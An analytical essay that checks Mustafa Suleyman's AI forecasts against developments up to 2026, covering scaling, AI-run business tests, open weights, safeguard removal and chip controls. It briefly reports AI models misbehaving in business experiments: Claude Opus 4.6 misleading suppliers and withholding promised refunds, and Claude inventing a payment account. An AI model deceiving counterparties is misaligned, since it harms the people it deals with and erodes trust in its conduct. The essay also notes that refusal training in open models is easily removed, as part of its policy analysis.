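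The match with Suleyman's number is mostly luck. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three other estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. Threefold growth compounds to 27-fold in three years, which lowers the product from 1,080 to 135. With Grok 4's compute and Ho and colleagues' rate, the product rises to 5,400.

Multiplying the two factors also assumes that they are independent. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements do little for small models and a lot for big ones. In an example with invented numbers, one design makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 operations and four times more efficient at 10^25. If real improvements behave like this, part of the measured gain in efficiency exists only because compute grew, and the two factors aren't independent.

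Patel and Han (2026) found a much slower rate in a small-scale experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a publicly available training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations using up to 10^19 operations. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the period, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together, these come to about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. The study covers only pre-training and public methods, so it probably understates what the leading laboratories achieved. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat sixfold a year as a constant.

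Even a product of exactly 1,000 wouldn't make Suleyman's forecast right, because he was predicting the size of training runs and told listeners to check him by counting chips. He treated efficiency as a separate trend, expecting models to keep getting "smaller and more efficient to train" for another three to five years. That was a good forecast, although he thought the savings would come mainly in running the models and that total training compute "doesn't go down hugely".

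This distinction matters for the "scale audits" he wanted the law to require, because an auditor who looked only at training compute would have recorded a modest rise for most of Anthropic's 2026 models and missed most of the change in what they could do. In an example Radar Digital gives from Kaplan's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

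### The Modern Turing Test

Suleyman thought Alan Turing's original test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, was obsolete. He proposed instead giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million by running a business. He connected this test with "artificial capable intelligence", his term for AI that can carry out complicated tasks in the world without being as general as AGI. Such a system would have to use other software, persuade people and get other AIs to do things.

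In 2023 Suleyman thought it plausible that within two years an AI would pass the test of turning $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. When Wiblin read this forecast back to him, he stressed a condition that press reports had omitted, "with minor human oversight". A person would register the company and manage the bank account. The AI would invent a product, negotiate the price with a manufacturer, and find a firm to ship the goods. This condition makes the forecast more modest, but Wiblin was right that it remained very demanding, since most people could not pass the test even with that help.

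The start-up Andon Labs has run some of the closest experiments. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine, and left them to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 at the end, while a human who tried the same task finished with $844. But every model failed in some runs, often after it misread a delivery schedule and never recovered.

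Andon Labs then lengthened the simulation to a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Both models achieved Suleyman's tenfold return, but with a two-hundredth of his starting capital and simulated customers. Opus 4.6 made some of its money by misleading suppliers and promising refunds that it never paid.

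A shop with real customers proved harder to run. For *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work, a division of labour much like the one Suleyman described. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who argued for them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that newer models and better tools had mostly ended the losses, though staff could still persuade the AI to make bad deals.

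The two years in Suleyman's forecast were over by then. He told the hosts of Moonshots that month that "agents don't really work yet", and agreed to celebrate with them once an AI had passed. He expected agents to become very good "in the next couple of years". One host took this to mean a pass in 2027, but Suleyman didn't name a year. Either way, his forecast was now about two years later than it had been in 2023.

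The test may also be a worse measure than it looks. If thousands of people try it, a few AIs will make $1 million by luck, and fraud can work as well as competence. Competition is a deeper problem, because tenfold returns in a few months exist only where few others have spotted the opportunity. Once anyone can rent an AI good enough to pass, its rivals will be using the same AI and the returns will disappear. The first success would be informative, but a long run of later failures wouldn't show that AI was bad at business.

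### Dates for office work

Suleyman's more recent forecasts concern ordinary jobs. In a February 2026 interview with the Financial Times, he predicted that AI would fully automate most of the work people do "sitting down at a computer", including accounting, legal work, marketing and project management, within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. In December he said models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028.

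Lichtenberg calls the new version "slightly roomier". The end of the window moved by up to 16 months in the ten months between the two statements. The claim itself also changed. A model can be better than an accountant at most of an accountant's tasks long before firms reorganise their work, settle who is liable for mistakes and hand the tasks over. The December version is more believable, but it would be easier to test if Suleyman had said which tasks count.

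### Does alignment get easier with scale?

Suleyman told Wiblin that alignment was one of the abilities that emerge "at each new order of magnitude in compute". He said developers had found larger models easier to constrain and better at "extremely nuanced and precise behaviours", although people had said after GPT-3 that language models would always be racist and toxic. This was a fair description of how chatbots talk, but it is less clear that size was the cause, since developers also put far more work into fine-tuning the later models.

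It is harder to know whether good behaviour in conversation tells us much about what a capable model will do when the stakes are high. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

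METR did not compare small models with large ones, so its review can't refute Suleyman directly. But if alignment reliably improved with scale, it should be easiest to vouch for the alignment of the most capable models. METR was instead reassured by the models' limited abilities, which will grow with further scaling.

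## Limiting who gets frontier AI: open weights and chips

In 2023 Suleyman opposed developers publishing the weights of every new frontier model indefinitely, but he did not oppose all open-source AI. He said he took "a lot of heat" for his position. He told 80,000 Hours that Meta had not materially increased any catastrophic risk by publishing the weights of Llama 2 that July, and that it was "actually good" to have such models available. He worried about models two, three or perhaps four orders of magnitude larger than those of 2023. Relative to GPT-4's training compute, that is 2 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^29 operations, and no known training run has reached the lower figure.

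He was much less clear about when the danger would arrive. He had tweeted that "naive open source", if left unchecked, would almost certainly cause catastrophe in 20 years' time. In the Wiblin interview he expected models 1,000 times larger within three years, which puts the middle of his danger range in 2026. He also agreed with Wiblin that restrictions had to start immediately, in anticipation of the danger. Two months later, according to Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023), he saw "no reason to interrupt what's happening in open source" and thought it might become concerning in perhaps a decade. He may have believed that very large models would exist for years before they became dangerous to release, but he didn't say so.

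Suleyman compared the spread of AI to social media, which gave individuals the reach of a newspaper. Most publishers were licensed and regulated, and the authorities could hold them to account, but much of that accountability disappeared once anyone could have millions of followers. He expected AI to spread the ability to act as widely as social media had spread the ability to publish. If developers publish the weights of models that can act in the world, he argued, individuals and small groups will get abilities that only organisations or states have had. He called the result "massively chaotic destabilising tools in the hands of absolutely everybody".

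The comparison supports worrying about proliferation more than it supports worrying about open weights in particular. Facebook and Twitter never gave away anything like a model's weights and could suspend any account at any time, but the consequences Suleyman dislikes still followed. A company that sells a frontier model to a hundred million customers through an API also spreads power widely.

Developers also lose control of a model once they release its weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists what a closed developer can do and an open one can't: detect misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards when someone finds a weakness, and withdraw the model altogether.

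### The case for open weights

Suleyman accepted much of the case for open source. He said that it was affordable, that anyone could experiment with it, and that it had been "the engine of progress in the past". He also thought open models were the easiest way to persuade people to take AI safety seriously, since they could see for themselves what the models could do.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues that some valuable work needs models that people own. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. East African farmers diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. AISI adds that organisations can keep their data private by running an open model themselves, and that no supplier can change or retire it. It also says that some safety research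 requires access to weights.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) say that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning how much harm an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools, after allowing for existing defences. They found that for most kinds of misuse, nobody had done the research needed to measure this. Openness also spreads decisions about AI beyond a few companies. That should matter to Suleyman, who told Wiblin that centralised power was as bad as proliferation.

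Suleyman himself used the marginal-risk test when he defended the release of Llama 2. He argued partly that dangerous knowledge was already all over the web, and that the question was what new risk a model added. But he also said that a model could make it easier to build a weapon by coaching someone who ran into trouble. A web page can't do that, so the argument that the information is already public gets weaker as models improve. It worked well for Llama 2, but it is a poor reason to publish a model that can give expert help.

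A critic had told Suleyman that restricting open source was like trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands. Suleyman called this "a very good rebuttal" and replied only that society still had to have the conversation. He gave a better answer later in the interview, when discussing his proposal to ban the use of AI in electioneering. He admitted that open models were already available for that purpose, but said a ban by the large providers would still help by making the practice a little harder and more taboo.

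The objection has become stronger since 2023 because the leading publishers of open weights have changed. The leader then was Meta, which American law could have stopped from publishing them. By 2026 the leaders were Chinese, and Meta released its Muse Spark model in April only through an API. In July the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models, but downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. As of October, the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over claims that they had copied American models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The government was relying instead on technical defences,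 limits on government purchasing and competition from American open models.

Suleyman also acknowledged "a total conflict of interest", because he had raised a great deal of money to build closed models and a rule against open ones would protect his company. He said he still believed he was right and hoped other people would make the argument too. Wiblin, who does not run an AI company, said he agreed.

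### How far behind open models are

Suleyman was "pretty confident" that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years, until September 2028 or later. Moments later, after discussing the cost of training runs, he said it was "super interesting that open source is so close". He seems to have been thinking of efficiency, since his example was small models that matched GPT-3 three years after its release.

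The forecast failed within a year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the first public closed model with an equal or better score to the release of each open model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was 71 days behind. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 130 days behind in January 2025.

Several larger open models followed in 2026. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which made it by far the largest open model at the time, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The French company Mistral published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026). Amazon published Ergo on December 1.

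Government evaluators have found somewhat longer gaps than Raschka. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. AISI tested only cyberattack skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar comparison by Epoch AI.

| Comparison | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
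| Suleyman's forecast | September 2023 | 2 to 3 years |
| Epoch AI, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |

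The estimates in the table differ partly because they use different tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with models about two months old. CAISI included private tests, which developers could not have prepared for. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public science exam, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on CAISI's private test of moving software between programming languages. Mantell and Stewart likewise report that open models struggled even with well-defined tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. The shortest estimates therefore probably understate the gap.

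Raschka points out that release dates also leave out models that laboratories have built but not released. But even the eight-month estimate is only a third of the low end of Suleyman's range. For his forecast to hold, closed laboratories would have to be holding back models for well over a year.

Suleyman has admitted part of the mistake. In December 2025 he told the Moonshots podcast that he had "totally" failed to foresee that the biggest companies would give away models that cost billions of dollars to train, though he said other people had predicted it. He thought the main effect was on cost rather than performance, because new companies could build on Meta's Llama models without first paying to train their own. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion to train its own models, and he recalled feeling that free models had undermined the whole basis of the company. The conflict of interest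 he conceded to Wiblin was therefore more pressing than it sounded, because free models were already hurting his business when he argued against releasing their successors.

A shorter lag makes his worry more urgent. A lag of two or three years would give governments time to study a dangerous capability in closed models and decide what to do before an open version appeared. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and by its measurements it has shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months.

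In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It cautioned that open models might not make similar jumps. By October, the open model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests, but open models had nearly caught up with the April models in six months, by which time the best closed models had reached 171.

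### Whether safeguards survive release

Wiblin began by saying it was trivial to remove the fine-tuning that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Suleyman disagreed, saying it took "significant expertise", and Wiblin backed down. He didn't need to, because AISI reports that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse such training.

Suleyman's other suggestion has held up better. He thought developers could remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, and that the knowledge would then be hard to put back, though he was "not 100% sure".

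O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with material related to biological threats filtered out. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, proving more than ten times as durable as models with earlier safeguards added after pre-training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool.

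Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pre-training data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Filtering therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, without a noticeable loss of useful abilities. Neither the filtered nor the unfiltered model scored far above guessing, though, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well filtering would work on a frontier model.

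Filtering suits biology because the most dangerous knowledge is specialised and most users will never need it. It is less suited to cyberattacks, because a model that can find and repair a flaw in a program has most of the skill needed to exploit one. A developer can't filter out the attacker's knowledge without also making the model worse at programming. Filtering is also voluntary, and it doesn't protect anyone from a model whose developer skipped it.

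### Harm so far, and limits based on size

Government tests show that open models can now carry out some attacks by themselves. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. However, the network had no active defenders. In a separate test of exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing, while the best closed models did so in about half of the cases.

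Evidence of actual harm is harder to interpret. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

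This is real harm, and open models contribute to it. But the report doesn't separate their share from that of resold access, so it doesn't establish their marginal risk. If open models vanished, some attackers would presumably buy more stolen accounts, and others would give up because of the price. AISI estimates that one attempt at the simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nothing recorded so far resembles the state-like power Suleyman described. The cyber tests also don't measure biological risks, and a single successful biological attack could do far more damage.

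Suleyman defined the dangerous models by their size, which has turned out to be a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that the open model Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a quarter of GPT-4's total, yet it scores 148 on Epoch AI's general index, against 126 for the original GPT-4. It roughly equals Grok 4, which xAI released six months earlier and trained with about 86 times as much compute. Gains in algorithmic efficiency keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability, so a fixed limit misses more and more of the models it was meant to cover.

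The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Kimi K2.5 falls below that line, although the European Commission can also designate smaller models. A compute limit still has some use as an easy first filter, because a developer knows its planned compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. But another of Suleyman's 2023 proposals is more promising for deciding whether to publish weights. He wanted the law to list harmful capabilities, such as coaching someone through making a biological or chemical weapon, and to require that models not make those things easier for non-specialists. Regulators could apply that test to a finished model of any size before its release.

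Size still limits who can run a model. Even with each weight compressed to four bits, Kimi K3 takes 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 18 H100s. "Absolutely everybody" can download it, but most people would have to rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts the model. Those companies could watch for misuse, as AI laboratories do, though a criminal group with some money could buy its own machines.

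### Chips as a choke point

The book recommends export controls as a way to buy time, but Suleyman sounded uneasy about them in the interview. He called the American controls of October 2022 "a declaration of economic war" and expected China to retaliate. He also doubted that the controls were working. Nvidia was selling China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. He thought using it slowed Chinese companies by 30% to 50%, which they could make up by buying 50% more chips. DeepSeek later trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 H800s, which supported his doubts.

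Suleyman predicted that China would be "flatly denied" the successor to Nvidia's Hopper chips, would find it very difficult to build its own, and would slow down considerably as a result. Within weeks of the interview, the United States banned sales of even the H800. Nvidia announced Hopper's successor, Blackwell, in March 2024, and the US government kept the leading Blackwell chips from China, as he had expected.

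Washington then loosened the controls on the older generation. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, the best of the Hopper chips, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The offer excluded Blackwell chips. So Suleyman was right about the generation he named, but China gained legal access to a better chip than the one it had lost in 2023.

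Chips also crossed the border illegally. According to Stan (*White House*, 2026), a White House official said in July 2026 that Moonshot AI had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed this. On December 3 Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). The White House official also accused Moonshot AI of distillation, which is training a model on a better model's answers. Zhou reports that Anthropic described industrial-scale attempts to distill its Claude models in October. Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of a rival's chips without owning them, and it works through a closed model's ordinary API.

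Suleyman was mostly right that China would struggle to replace Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. They are still good enough for some commercial use. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026).

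He was wrong to expect this to hold Chinese models back for long. Seven per cent of Colossus 2 equals about 100,000 H100s. By the arithmetic used for Inflection's cluster, such a site could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 60 times what Kimi K2.5 needed. Training on Huawei's chips is harder in practice, but China's chip shortage limits how many models it can train and how many users it can serve more than its ability to produce a strong model. Without the controls, the lag might be shorter than the three to eight months evaluators find, or it might disappear.

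Chip controls are therefore a reasonable tool for competition between states, where total computing power matters. They do little about Suleyman's main fear, a small group with a powerful model, because once a Chinese laboratory publishes such a model's weights, the group needs only enough chips to run one copy.
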